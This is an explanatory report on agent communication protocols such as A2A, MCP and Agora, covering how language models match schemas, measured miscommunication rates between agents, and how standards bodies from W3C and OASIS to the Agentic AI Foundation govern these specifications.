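This failure was at least easy to diagnose, because the error message identified the missing field. A hand-written client might fail less obviously. If it polls a task's state until it receives `completed`, it could keep polling long after the server starts returning `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`.

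Libraries can handle much of the incompatibility between versions. Microsoft updated its agent framework to the new A2A with almost no changes for its users, because the framework handles the messages for them. But the libraries weren't all updated together. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the specification froze, and according to the software project Quarkus, the developers of the Java library deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3 in their first 1.0 preview. Schema.org also renamed its terms, but a few search engines were the main readers of its data and could support both names. Every A2A client has to read Agent Cards, so every client needs to support both the old and new forms.

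MCP's July release made breaking changes beyond field names. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the maintainers removed the opening handshake, in which client and server agreed on a version, and the sessions that linked one call to the next. They also changed the error for a missing resource from −32002 to −32602, which MCP also uses for unknown tools. A program that identifies missing resources by the old number would now misinterpret the error.

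The maintainers removed sessions so that any copy of a server could answer any request, which makes a busy service easier to run. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges "some migration cost", especially for developers who depended on session identifiers. The same release introduced a policy of waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. It was introduced too late to cover sessions, but it does cover several older features that still work.

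Fixing an A2A agent's server may not restore contact with the agent. When a company registers an agent with Google's Gemini Enterprise, the platform stores its own copy of the Agent Card. According to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, someone must update that copy after the agent's owner upgrades the server and switches on compatibility.

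## Can language models replace a shared ontology?

A language model can usually match one firm's "zip code" to another's "postal code", which removes much of the translation work that held back semantic web services. It is less reliable when two descriptions leave out a distinction that matters, partly because it may not detect the omission. Several groups have therefore gone back to fixed formats or formal vocabularies, with models now doing some of the writing.

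### Translation without a formal description

People had to write each correspondence as a rule for WSMO's mediators. In *Position* (2026), Sharma, de Vos and colleagues propose that each agent instead publish an "interaction document" explaining what it needs and what it returns. The document can be a schema, a page of English or anything in between. Another agent's model reads it, adapts its messages, and asks a question in plain language if something is unclear. Sharma and colleagues say this freedom of format is the main difference between their proposal and KQML and FIPA. They also argue against translation layers between protocols, because these break when either side changes.

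Testing this meant changing about 200 lines of code in each of three protocols: A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (which has since merged into A2A) and a research protocol called Agora. Agents on different protocols could then find and talk to one another. The changes added one to three milliseconds to a request, while the model took 3.3 seconds to write its answer. These measurements don't show how often an agent misread another's document.

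### How well do models match fields?

Researchers usually test translation with *schema matching*, in which a program takes a field from one schema and looks for the field with the same meaning in another. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram, 2026) reports results from 41 such tasks with 3,162 scored fields, from areas such as hospital records and accounting. The paper's system used a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and its first answer was correct for 75.7% of fields on average.

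By default, the system chose one table in the target database and searched mainly there. Removing this limit raised average accuracy to 83.1%, but the effect varied widely. Accuracy fell 30 points on one hospital task and rose 52 points on a task built from database views. Even two fields in the same table could need opposite settings. A currency field needed the limit because another table had a field of the same name, while the correct match for an invoice number was outside the chosen table. Kirlik and colleagues therefore ran the system both ways and had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, choose whenever the answers differed. This raised accuracy to 91.5% and cost about one cent per field.

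At that price, even a large number of mappings is affordable. Twenty parties with their own vocabularies need 190 mappings, one for each pair. If each party has 20 fields, that makes 3,800 fields to match, for about $38. But at 91.5% accuracy, about 320 of the matches would be wrong, and someone would have to find them.

Chen, Zhang and Jagadish (2026), in *ConStruM*, show how much accuracy depends on what the model gets to see. They used two long-running American household surveys and picked questions that had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the same questionnaire. GPT-5.4 had to find the matching question in a later round of the survey:

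| What the model saw | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| only the descriptions of the question and of 20 candidates | 51.6% |
| every question in both rounds | 84.3% |
| selected context, with notes on how similar questions differ | 95.4% |

The model did worse with all the context than with a good selection of it, even when Chen and colleagues gave it the same candidates both times. The selection cost about 21 cents per match, including preparation, and helped a smaller model much less. On one survey, GPT-5.4 got every match right with the selected context, while GPT-5.4-mini reached only 48.8%. These questions were designed to be hard, and on two ordinary benchmarks of medical records the extra context made no significant difference.

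Matching whole ontologies is harder because a class in one may correspond to a combination of classes and relations in the other. *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data* (2025) scores matchers from 0 to 1, penalizing both wrong and missed matches. On one dataset, the best score for simple one-to-one matches was 0.09, from a system using Qwen3-14B, and the best for complex matches was 0.34, from a matcher called CANARD. Qwen3-14B is a small model, so these results are weak evidence about what the strongest models can do.

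### Distinctions that nobody wrote down

In the survey test, the information that settled each match was somewhere in the questionnaire. Chen and colleagues give a similar example from a hospital database with two time fields, CHARTTIME and STORETIME. A model given only CHARTTIME may be unable to determine whether to match it with the time of an observation or the time someone recorded it. The description of STORETIME defines it as the time when staff entered or validated the observation, which implies that CHARTTIME is the time of the observation itself.

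The shop that sold the clinic a treadmill has only one date field. Neither its description nor the fitter's mentions dispatch, so "delivery date" looks like a perfect match. A model might have learned that some shops use the term for the day of dispatch, but it would have to detect a possible mismatch before asking for clarification. The survey test provides no evidence that it would, because the model had to choose a match every time.

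*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) proposes a protocol that makes agents ask about unclear requests. Its example is a request for a flight to "New York". The message is valid in form, but the agent that receives it may assume JFK when the customer wanted Newark. Under the proposal, two agents first agree on a named and versioned schema for the subject, such as travel. The receiving agent's software then checks each request against the schema and sends back a formal query about any value that is missing or ambiguous.

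They tested this on general-knowledge questions with more than one reading, and on flight requests that didn't name an airline. The table gives the share of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Ambiguous questions | Flights with no airline named |
|---|---|---|
| Model must guess | 35% | 0% |
| Model may ask if it sees a need | 44% | 67% |
| Schema triggers the query | 52% | 72% |

The number of model calls helps to explain the difference between the columns. When the model was free to ask, it averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question. A clarifying question takes at least one extra call, so the model asked about at most one in ten of them. On the flights it averaged almost three calls. A missing airline is easier to notice than a second reading of a sentence that already seems clear.

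Fleming and colleagues then kept the query step but withheld the list of possible readings. Accuracy on a sample of the ambiguous questions fell from 51% to 35%, about the same as guessing, while accuracy on the flights stayed at 72%. Doing better than guessing on the ambiguous questions therefore depended on the list, which the dataset's annotators had written beforehand. A schema has the same weakness as an ontology: its author has to know in advance that a term such as "delivery date" has two meanings. Real use would probably be harder than the test, because the simulated user always gave the right answer when asked.

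*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rated 18 agent protocols on whether they help agents clarify requests, share context and verify that they mean the same thing. MCP got the lowest mark on all three. For example, an MCP server can offer a tool called `book_flight` with a precise input schema, but the agent that calls it may have a different idea of what a booking includes. A2A, Agora and PXP were among the few protocols that did better.

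The researchers based these ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and at least one rating may be out of date, since MCP's July release lets a server reply with questions. But being able to send questions only helps an agent that realizes it should ask one. Yuan and colleagues add that developers make up for what a protocol lacks with prompts and extra code, which other developers can't see and have to write again for themselves. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that agents that talk in natural language face the misunderstandings that formal agent languages were meant to prevent.

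### Ten handoffs in a row

Small error rates add up when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose each agent understands the previous one correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that ten handoffs in a row all succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

For a chain of ten handoffs to succeed 99% of the time, each handoff would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. This calculation is an illustration, and it assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. A later agent may catch an earlier mistake. Agents that run on the same model may also misread the same requests in the same way. If each handoff succeeded 98% of the time and all ten agents always made the same errors together, 98% of chains would succeed, but no agent in the other 2% would notice anything wrong.

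Measured rates of misunderstanding are rare. *G2CP* provides some from a system for diagnosing faults in a hydraulic press, in which several specialized agents work together. Its developers ran the same 500 test queries with three kinds of message between the agents:

| Messages between agents | Correct answers | Share of failures due to miscommunication |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 67% | 31% |
| JSON | 74% | 19% |
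| G2CP | 90% | 0% |

The last column counts only failed queries. Miscommunication spoiled about 10% of all queries with free text and 5% with JSON. Agreeing on a structure therefore roughly halved these failures, but a well-formed JSON message can still refer to the wrong bearing. The agents used GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, and current models would probably misunderstand each other less often.

### Pointing to a shared graph

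G2CP's agents share a knowledge graph, which for the hydraulic press covers its parts, faults and repair procedures. In free text, one agent might ask another to find the repair procedure for "the bearing". In G2CP it sends:

```
REQUEST TRAVERSE
  FROM {Part:B-4521}  VIA {addressed_by}
  DEPTH 1  RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

This tells the other agent to start at part B-4521, follow each "addressed by" relation for one step, and return what it finds. The agent can't confuse this bearing with another one, and anyone with a copy of the graph can repeat the operation and compare the results. Language models still turn the user's question into operations like this one and write the final answer. The messages between agents used 73% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

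The developers also tried the system on 21 real cases from two companies. It diagnosed 18 correctly, compared with 11 for the free-text version. One of its three failures involved a custom-modified part that wasn't in the graph, and another began with a report of "intermittent noise", which was too vague to match any entry. Sharing a graph stops agents from misinterpreting each other's references, but the system can still misinterpret a person's fault report.

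Building the graph also takes a lot of work. The developers estimate 200 to 500 hours for a new field. For the hydraulic press, two engineers worked through a 312-page manual, and three technicians then corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing relations. A factory might well pay for this because it would use the results every day, much as biologists use the Gene Ontology, but the clinic, the shop and the fitter share no graph and have nobody to build one.

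### Agora's middle course

Agora was designed for agents with different owners. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, start from a trade-off. Agents need to be able to discuss any subject, at a low running cost, and without much work for programmers, but no single format offers all three. Prose covers every subject, but a model has to read and write each message. A banking interface is cheap to run but only covers banking. RDF can describe almost anything, but programmers have to build each ontology into their agents. (One of the paper's co-authors is Michael Wooldridge, who had posed the conformance testing problem for the earlier agent languages.)

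Agora's answer is to use prose for rare messages and a fixed format for frequent ones. In the researchers' first demonstration, an agent that manages guided tours in London asks a weather agent for forecasts:

1. At first it asks in prose, and the weather agent's model looks up the forecast and replies in prose.
2. As the costs mount, the two agents negotiate a format. A request will contain a place and a date. The reply will contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres, and one of four words for the weather.
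3. They record the format in a plain-text *protocol document*.
4. Each agent's model writes ordinary code to handle its side, and from then on the code exchanges the messages without a model.
5. If the code fails, the agents go back to prose.

Each message identifies the document by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the text. Any change to the text produces a different hash, so no central body has to assign names or version numbers. Other agents can download the document and use the format without negotiating.

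Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043, while an exchange in prose cost $0.020 on average. After n exchanges, the format is cheaper if

0.020n > 0.043

so it pays for itself from the third exchange. In a second demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests, such as booking hotel rooms and ordering food. This cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with prose alone. The researchers had told the agents in advance where to find each other.

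These figures are dated, since the agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cheaper models lower the cost of both negotiating a format and exchanging messages in prose, so the format might still recover its cost after a few exchanges, but it would save less money each time.

The demonstrations compared costs and didn't measure how often agents misunderstood each other. A written format can help prevent misunderstandings, as the weather agents' choice of Celsius shows. But a matching hash proves only that both agents have the same text. If the text doesn't define "delivery date", the shop's code and the fitter's could still treat it differently, and they would repeat the mistake on every order. Someone who discovers the mistake can then correct the document and have both sides rewrite their code, which is an advantage over prose.

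Agora seems to have had more influence on research than on commercial systems. Yuan and colleagues gave it full marks for clarification, context and verification, and Sharma and colleagues used it in their test. Emilov (2026), in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines the related question of whether agents can implement and change a shared protocol from its description alone. MCP and A2A instead use one message format for everyone, with prose inside it.

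### The return of explicit ontologies

Other designers have gone back to the semantic web's tools. In the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), each agent publishes a description in JSON-LD, the RDF-based format that many websites use for schema.org markup. The description lists the agent's actions, their inputs and outputs, and the rules for when a person must authorize one. JSON-LD can link each term to a web identifier, so agents can distinguish different terms that share a name. Yuan and colleagues rate ANP highly for shared context and verification but give it the lowest mark for clarification.

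*Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF hasn't endorsed this one. Its four authors work for AsiaInfo, a Chinese software company.

The draft requires two agents to compare their ontologies before they start a task. They can proceed if the ontologies are the same or if a table of mappings connects them. Otherwise, they must reject the task or use a fallback. Messages should carry a *semantic profile* that names the ontology, its version, and the purpose of the request. The profile can also define particular words. In the draft's example, a request to translate a technical document specifies that "LLM" means a large language model and not a Master of Laws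 degree. If a profile gives the subject as computer science but links "LLM" to the degree, the receiving agent should reject it or ask for a correction.

The draft's mapping tables are meant to help when two agents use different ontologies, which FIPA's ontology field could not do. Each table should include a confidence score, and an agent should reject a mapping with a low score or ask the user to confirm it, though the draft leaves each agent to choose its own threshold. By contrast, `owl:sameAs` treats every match as certain. In one example, a table maps a service that summarizes radiology reports to one that summarizes clinical notes, with a confidence of 0.91. That score is only useful if about 91% of mappings with such scores are correct. The draft also warns that attackers could tamper with the tables.

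Under this scheme, the treadmill shop could attach a note to its date:

```
"termBindings": [
  { "term": "delivery date", "sense": "retail:DispatchDate" } ]
```

The fitter's agent would then know not to send anyone that day. But the draft doesn't include vocabularies for particular industries, so someone in retail would still have to define DispatchDate. A language model could write the definition in seconds and fill in the note for each order, but the shop's staff would first have to tell it which date they mean.

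### Which costs have fallen?

Language models have reduced the work of writing the most. A model can work from a paragraph of English, whereas OWL-S and WSMO needed a formal description, and it can draft a schema or a mapping table on request. Matching the terms of two vocabularies costs cents, so firms no longer have to agree on a common vocabulary just to avoid paying for translations.

Checking the mappings, however, now takes more work. Unlike a mediator's rule, a model's mapping may change from one order to the next, and a wrong mapping looks no different from a right one. Agora and the IETF draft both allow the mapping to be stored, so that someone can check it once instead of for every order, but that person still needs to know what both firms mean.

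The work has also moved from the publisher to the reader. The shop now writes a few sentences instead of a formal description, and the clinic pays for its agent to interpret them. Asking less of publishers helped schema.org spread, and it should help the new protocols too. But when a search engine misreads a page, it only shows a poor result. If the clinic's agent misreads the shop's description, the clinic has to pay the fitter for a wasted visit, even though only the shop could have made the description clearer.

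## Who controls the standards, and does it matter?

If A2A had required an arrival date field for goods, the treadmill shop would have had to fill it in, and the fitter would probably have come on the right day. Someone would first have to propose the field, and the people who control A2A would have to accept it. Earlier standards divided these powers in very different ways. These differences seem to have affected whose needs a standard served more than whether it spread.

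### How W3C, OASIS and schema.org decided

W3C produced RDF and OWL under rules built around paying member organizations. According to W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Process Document* (2003), a working group consisted of a chair, member representatives, W3C staff and invited experts. W3C had no membership priced for individuals. According to *An Outsider's Guide to the W3C*, open-source developers get no discount, though invited experts pay nothing. W3C's Director, then Tim Berners-Lee, judged whether there was consensus. Before a specification could become a standard, the group had to show that people had implemented it and that the implementations worked together. W3C (2004) kept this requirement in the rules it issued the month OWL became a standard.

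OASIS, a consortium that sets standards for business data, was responsible for UDDI and for BPEL, a language for combining web services into business processes. Under OASIS's *TC Process (16 September 2002)* (2002), any three eligible people could start a committee. At the committee stage, individual members voted, not organizations. A specification needed two-thirds of the whole committee in favour and no more than a quarter against. A company with six employees on a committee of 20 could therefore block a specification if they all voted against it.

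To become an OASIS Standard, a specification then needed the approval of the member organizations. Later rules also required three organizations to confirm in writing that they were using it. OASIS's *TC Process (25 January 2007)* (2007) calls each confirmation a Statement of Use. This requirement delayed some small committees whose implementers were mostly non-members, so in 2012 OASIS let non-members supply two of the three statements.

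| | W3C | OASIS | schema.org at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | member organizations and invited experts | individual members and employees of member organizations | three search companies |
| Who paid | member organizations | members | the three companies |
| Who decided | the Director, after review by members | the committee, then the member organizations | the three companies |
| What had to work first | implementations that worked together | later, use by three organizations | no formal rule, but all three ran search engines |

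Tests for working software were sensible, but they couldn't show whether anyone would publish data. Two reasoners can draw identical conclusions from an ontology of clinics before any clinic has used it. UDDI's public registry, run by three large companies, still filled up with dead entries. Schema.org had no test for working software, but Google switched its search snippets to the Schema.org vocabulary the year it launched, so Google was reading publishers' data from the start.

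### Schema.org opens up, then returns to Google

On 8 June 2011, at least 27 people met, some of them online, to discuss schema.org, which had launched days earlier. The minutes, W3C's *SemTech 2011 BOF on structured data in HTML and vocabularies* (2011), record a tense meeting. Kavi Goel of Google said that the earlier formats and vocabularies had not converged and that the confusion was getting worse. The companies behind schema.org had kept their group small so that it was more likely to finish. Dan Brickley, then at VU University Amsterdam, objected in the meeting's online chat that "it's not for a couple of big companies to decide by fiat". He later joined Google and ran schema.org's daily operations.

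The companies opened the project in stages. In October 2011 they moved discussion to a public W3C mailing list (*W3C “Web Schemas” group is our new public feedback forum* (2011)), but according to Guha and colleagues, they made most of the first year's decisions privately. In 2014 the files moved to GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone could propose an edit. In April 2015 a W3C community group became the main forum. The steering group, which approved releases, added two outside experts and offered W3C a seat.

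The search companies still held most of the seats on the steering group. *About Schema.org* lists nine regular participants from the search engines and a chair, R.V. Guha of Google, who served in a personal capacity. But *How We Work*, the project's written procedure, says that no release had ever gone out without the group's unanimous agreement, so in practice any member could block one. By convention, members from the same company needed to give only one approval between them.

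This arrangement no longer holds. According to *Relationship between CG and Schema.org*, which the community group last revised on 30 October 2026, Google now runs schema.org directly, much as it runs Chromium and Android. Google has ultimate control because it owns the domain name. Public discussion had faded well before this. W3C's archive of the main mailing list holds 623 messages from 2016 and 31 from 2025, though some discussion may have moved to GitHub, where the project tracks its issues. The blog Story Needle had argued years earlier that Google dominated the project despite the W3C group.

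The closed start probably helped the companies launch schema.org quickly, because three competitors had to agree on about 300 classes and the public groups had spent years without settling on a common format. But an open group could finish a vocabulary too. Tantek Çelik, a developer of the rival *microformats*, pointed out at the June meeting that Google had successfully worked with his open community on markup for recipes and reviews. The closed group's main achievement was getting several search engines to accept the same vocabulary, and it might have managed that in public too.

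Most of schema.org's growth also came after October 2011. Outsiders wrote much of what it later added, including its terms for news, online shopping and educational materials. The BBC and other broadcasters improved its terms for television and radio. A closed group might have struggled to recruit this help, so opening the group may have contributed as much as starting it closed.

### Three ways to mark up a name

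The angriest dispute in 2011 was over how to write the markup. As Halpin pointed out on a W3C mailing list that June, companies that published their own vocabulary were doing exactly what the semantic web was meant to allow. People were upset because the companies had promoted Microdata instead of RDFa. Both put labels in the tags around a page's visible text. RDFa came from W3C's work on RDF, while Microdata was developed as part of HTML5, the new version of the language for web pages. JSON-LD, which became important later, puts the data in a separate block. A clinic could write its name in any of the three:

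```
RDFa:       <p vocab="(schema.org)" typeof="MedicalClinic">
              <span property="name">Hartman and Strauss</span></p>

Microdata:  <p itemscope itemtype="(schema.org's MedicalClinic)">
              <span itemprop="name">Hartman and Strauss</span></p>

JSON-LD:    { "@context": "(schema.org)",
              "@type": "MedicalClinic",
              "name": "Hartman and Strauss" }
```

Mendelsohn (2011), writing for W3C's Technical Architecture Group, described the problems that competition between RDFa and Microdata would create for publishers and developers. Publishers who used both formats had to write everything twice, while those who chose one depended on programs that could read it. Developers had to either write extra code to support both formats or lose some of the data.

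At the June meeting, researcher Giovanni Tummarello said that supporting both formats would take one line in schema.org's documentation and one line of code, because programs that could read RDFa already existed. Goel replied that it would take more than one line of code. Goel had said earlier in the meeting that good tools and feedback for webmasters were costly to provide, and that 78% of webmasters didn't get their markup fully right.

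Google also had evidence against RDFa. Guha (2011) reported that, in a sample of tens of millions of pages, webmasters using RDFa made about three times as many errors as those using other formats. More than 40% of the errors came from confusing two attributes, `property` and `rel`. Roughly, `property` was for text, such as a clinic's name, and `rel` was for links, such as one to its map. Removing 40% of the errors would still leave RDFa with about 1.8 times the error rate of the other formats (3 × 0.6). These were Google's own figures, but unlike the theoretical arguments for RDFa, they measured what ordinary webmasters did.

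The architecture group asked W3C to set up a task force that might have merged the two formats. But according to W3C's *TAG Product* (2012), the task force was limited to a technical analysis, and the architecture group ended its work on the issue in January 2012 with both formats still in place. By then RDFa's designers had announced a simpler version, RDFa Lite, which needs only `property`. Guha and colleagues credit Microdata with prompting some of these improvements, so the rivalry also had benefits.

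Schema.org began to welcome RDFa in 2012, under a policy it called "Microdata and more" (W3C's *Schema.org, OGP, and RDFa 1.1…*). But Sporny (2013), who had chaired the W3C group behind RDFa, complained that Schema.org's documentation still steered developers to Microdata, and that they would use whatever the search engines told them to use. McCathie Nevile (2012), who worked for Yandex and was on the other side of the debate, thought RDFa was generally the better technology but saw W3C's job as setting standards for whatever the market chose.

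Most publishers later chose JSON-LD, a format that Sporny had helped write but that neither side had been defending in 2011. It suits pages that a program assembles in the visitor's browser, and a site's software can add it without changing the visible text. Schema.org endorsed it, and Google came to recommend it. In July 2026, W3Techs (2026) found JSON-LD on 54.3% of websites and Microdata on 22.1%. W3C never had to choose between the formats because the search engines did the work of reading several.

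### Who pays for the Agentic AI Foundation, and who sits on it?

MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, launched in December 2025. MCP was one of its first three projects. A2A joined in August 2026, and by 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members. What they pay and receive depends on their level. These are the Agentic AI Foundation's listed dues for organizations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

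| Level | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | a say in electing a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | may nominate people for committees |
| Associate | free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | no vote or board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) limits Platinum membership to eight organizations, and all eight places are taken. Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board gave each Platinum member one seat on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the foundation's list of committee members, Anthropic has the chair and Microsoft the co-chair, and the other members come from Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare,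 Bloomberg and AWS. Fewer than 3% of the foundation's member organizations hold all the committee's seats.

The day after the launch, a subscriber to a W3C mailing list on web agents called this a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, charge fees too. They do, but at AAIF a larger fee brings more influence, whereas W3C's 2003 rules gave every member organization one representative on the Advisory Committee and required W3C to ensure that none received preferential treatment.

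Smaller members can still join working groups on subjects such as identity and security, and anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings. But Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's site, that members who wanted to contribute found the route "foggy".

### Who can block a change to MCP?

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims that the foundation's neutral governance protects A2A "from single-vendor constraints". But a project's maintainers edit its specification, not the committee that admits the project, and neutral hosting doesn't by itself replace those maintainers.

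Under the rules MCP's maintainers adopted in 2025, when Anthropic still owned it, two lead maintainers could veto any change, and both worked for Anthropic. In February 2026, Nalley said the foundation had yet to define MCP's formal governance model, including its process for making changes. If the new model keeps the veto, the move to the foundation will have changed who owns MCP but not who can reject a new field.

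MCP's first official extension is better evidence that Anthropic doesn't control everything. MCP Apps, released in January 2026, lets a tool return an interactive form or chart instead of text. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's software kit and a community project called MCP-UI. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it within a month. Nalley credits the move to neutral governance with making this agreement between close competitors possible. But both companies are Platinum members, so the case shows little about what happens when a small firm wants something the large ones don't.

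The foundation probably does make it hard for Anthropic to take back control of MCP. The Linux Foundation normally holds the names and domains of the projects it hosts, whereas Google could take direct control of schema.org because it owned the name. Anyone may copy the specification and develop a rival version, but a rival is of little use unless ChatGPT, Claude and other popular applications support it. This gives the companies that make those applications influence over the protocol beyond any powers they have under a charter.

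### The case for control by implementers

This influence may be a good thing. In another post to a W3C list, McCathie Nevile argued that schema.org would never have spread as it did without search engines that planned to use it. People who must build and run the software have a reason to reject terms that nobody will read. The community group's *Relationship between CG and Schema.org* still warns that proposing a term without an application to use it is usually counterproductive. OWL-S and WSMO had no such check, and researchers added features that no working service needed.

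The argument is convincing about usability, but implementers also decide which uses are worth supporting. A search company has little reason to add a term that would help clinics but not its search results. The maker of a popular agent may likewise see little reason to add a delivery field that matters mainly to shops and fitters.

Extensions reduce this problem. GS1, which manages product barcodes, published its own vocabulary to extend schema.org and runs it under its own rules. A2A also allows extensions, so retailers could define separate dates for dispatch and arrival without needing approval from its maintainers, but nobody else's agent would have to read the new fields.

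### What W3C, the IETF and NIST are doing

The older standards bodies play a smaller part in the agent protocols. Some of W3C's discussion of web agents takes place in community groups, which can't issue W3C standards. The IETF charges no membership fee, and anyone can join its working groups' mailing lists or submit a draft, as AsiaInfo employees did with one on agents' ontologies.

One IETF project does affect MCP directly. MCP's tool definitions use JSON Schema, which had not yet been formally standardized. IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)* (2026) shows that the IETF chartered a working group for it on 30 April 2026, and that the group is due to submit a proposed standard by the end of May 2027. AAIF's members can take part but won't have reserved seats. This gives outsiders a way to influence how MCP tools describe their inputs, but not what those descriptions mean.

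NIST and Mozilla joined AAIF as Associate Members in the quarter before October 2026. Associates can take part in the foundation's technical work but can't vote.

There may be more room for these bodies in agent identity, which means proving which agent is acting and for whom. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that tool access and communication have largely converged on MCP and A2A, while identity has many competing approaches. The most downloaded of these, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, establishes which agent is making a request but not whom it acts for. Edwards runs two companies in this field and so has an interest in it staying open to competition. But the paper's comparison uses downloads and development activity, and shows that the most heavily announced specifications are often not the most used. That is a reason for caution about A2A's list of more than 150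 supporting organizations.

### Governance compared with other causes of success

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), a 2008 study by Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba for the Internet Architecture Board, compared internet protocols that had spread, such as HTTP, with others that had not. The most important factors at the start were that a protocol met a real need and that people could adopt it gradually, with early adopters benefiting before everyone else joined. Open specifications and freely available code made a difference mainly when rivals offered similar benefits. Thaler and Aboba found no sign that an open process for maintaining the specification was important for initial success, though they thought it might matter later, as a protocol grew beyond its original purpose.

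The web's vocabularies fit this account fairly well:

| | Benefit to an early adopter | Openness at first |
|---|---|---|
| OWL | small for an ordinary website | public drafts and review by members |
| UDDI's public registry | small | written by companies, then passed to OASIS |
| schema.org | better search results | closed decisions, public vocabulary |

MCP also fits this pattern. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted it while Anthropic still owned it, and a developer could connect one useful tool without waiting for anyone else to connect theirs. Neutral hosting came later, so it can't explain that adoption, but it may explain why competitors are willing to keep depending on MCP. Thaler and Aboba expected open maintenance to matter at this later stage.

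Their study is limited because they chose the cases themselves, and because a protocol's history rarely lets anyone separate the effects of its governance from those of its usefulness. Many of their examples also come from the lower levels of the internet, where two programs can usually agree on what a message means. A vocabulary for clinics or deliveries needs people who know those trades, and schema.org got much of that knowledge only after it opened up to outsiders. Google's direct control will test whether schema.org still needs them. A decline in outside contributions would first affect additions to the vocabulary, since existing markup stays in place anyway.

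## What does the history predict for agent protocols?

The history of the semantic web suggests four predictions about agent protocols. Each could turn out to be wrong by the end of 2028:

| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small protocols for message structure spread further than protocols that fix meaning | developers can connect one tool at a time without first agreeing on terms | a protocol that requires a shared ontology overtakes MCP or A2A |
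| Shared vocabularies appear first where one application rewards them | schema.org spread once search engines gave better snippets to sites that used it | agents make a large share of purchases, and shops still have no common checkout vocabulary |
| No single ontology spreads across many trades | each trade's terms need experts to maintain them, and few people outside the trade would pay for that | agents in several unrelated industries routinely use the same ontology |
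| Open registries fill up with dead or misleading entries | registration costs almost nothing, and nobody gains by removing bad entries | at least 80% of a random sample from an unfiltered registry works |

In 2007, Al-Masri and Mahmoud found 80% of valid service descriptions through search engines. MCP's success so far can't confirm the prediction about small protocols, because anyone making it now already knows that MCP has spread.

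### Petrova and colleagues' markers for 2028

Petrova and colleagues draw seven lessons from three decades of work on agents, and several bear on these predictions. One is that an agent standard succeeds when it runs on technology developers already use. FIPA's agents needed a special platform, whereas MCP and A2A send JSON messages over HTTP, which browsers use to fetch web pages. This is another reason to expect small protocols to spread, at least until the Web's underlying technologies change.

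People who supply services to open networks of agents need some reward, but the protocol doesn't have to deliver it. Petrova and colleagues say the semantic web failed to scale because maintaining ontologies brought in no revenue, and they expect protocols without a plan for payment to fail too. This seems too narrow, since sites that added schema.org markup got better search results, not payments, and research grants pay for the Gene Ontology.

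They also claim that every centralized method of discovery has failed on the open Web, and predict that the MCP Registry will fail as UDDI did. Web search is a counterexample, because a few companies run it and it works. They class A2A's Agent Cards as centralized too, although each card sits on its publisher's own domain. Since UDDI's registry decayed for lack of maintenance, the MCP Registry's future may depend more on maintenance than on centralization.

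Petrova and colleagues' main thesis is that the work of interpretation has moved from the agent platform, in FIPA's time, to the people who annotated data, and now to the language model. Each change made agents more flexible or easier to connect, but the latest one made their interpretations hard to verify. Petrova and colleagues expect the next phase to make agents somewhat easier to verify again through "verified contracts", including automatic checks on what tools return and *signed tool manifests*. A signed manifest lists a server's tools and carries a digital signature, so a client can detect changes to the list.

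They expect that in 2028 at least half of publicly registered MCP servers will require signed manifests, and that the main remaining problem will be enforcing contracts rather than resolving ambiguous meanings. They say their thesis is weaker if either prediction is wrong.

They cite signed manifests in MCP's November 2025 specification as an early sign, but the registry can't show how many servers use them. In August, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the official registry. The registry's format has no place for tool definitions, so none of the records contained them, and a researcher would have to connect to each server to see them.

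MCP's optional safety annotations suggest that the marker is ambitious. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of the tools on a random sample of servers had none. Signed manifests will probably reach half of all servers only if a popular application, such as ChatGPT, refuses to connect to servers without them. The other marker has no agreed measure, so people could still disagree in 2028 about whether it has come true.

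### How much can a few past cases show?

The four predictions rest on hindsight explanations of about half a dozen cases. Sharma and colleagues argue similarly for minimal standards, citing the success of HTTP, e-mail and TCP/IP (the protocols that carry data across the internet) and the failure of OSI, a rival to TCP/IP.

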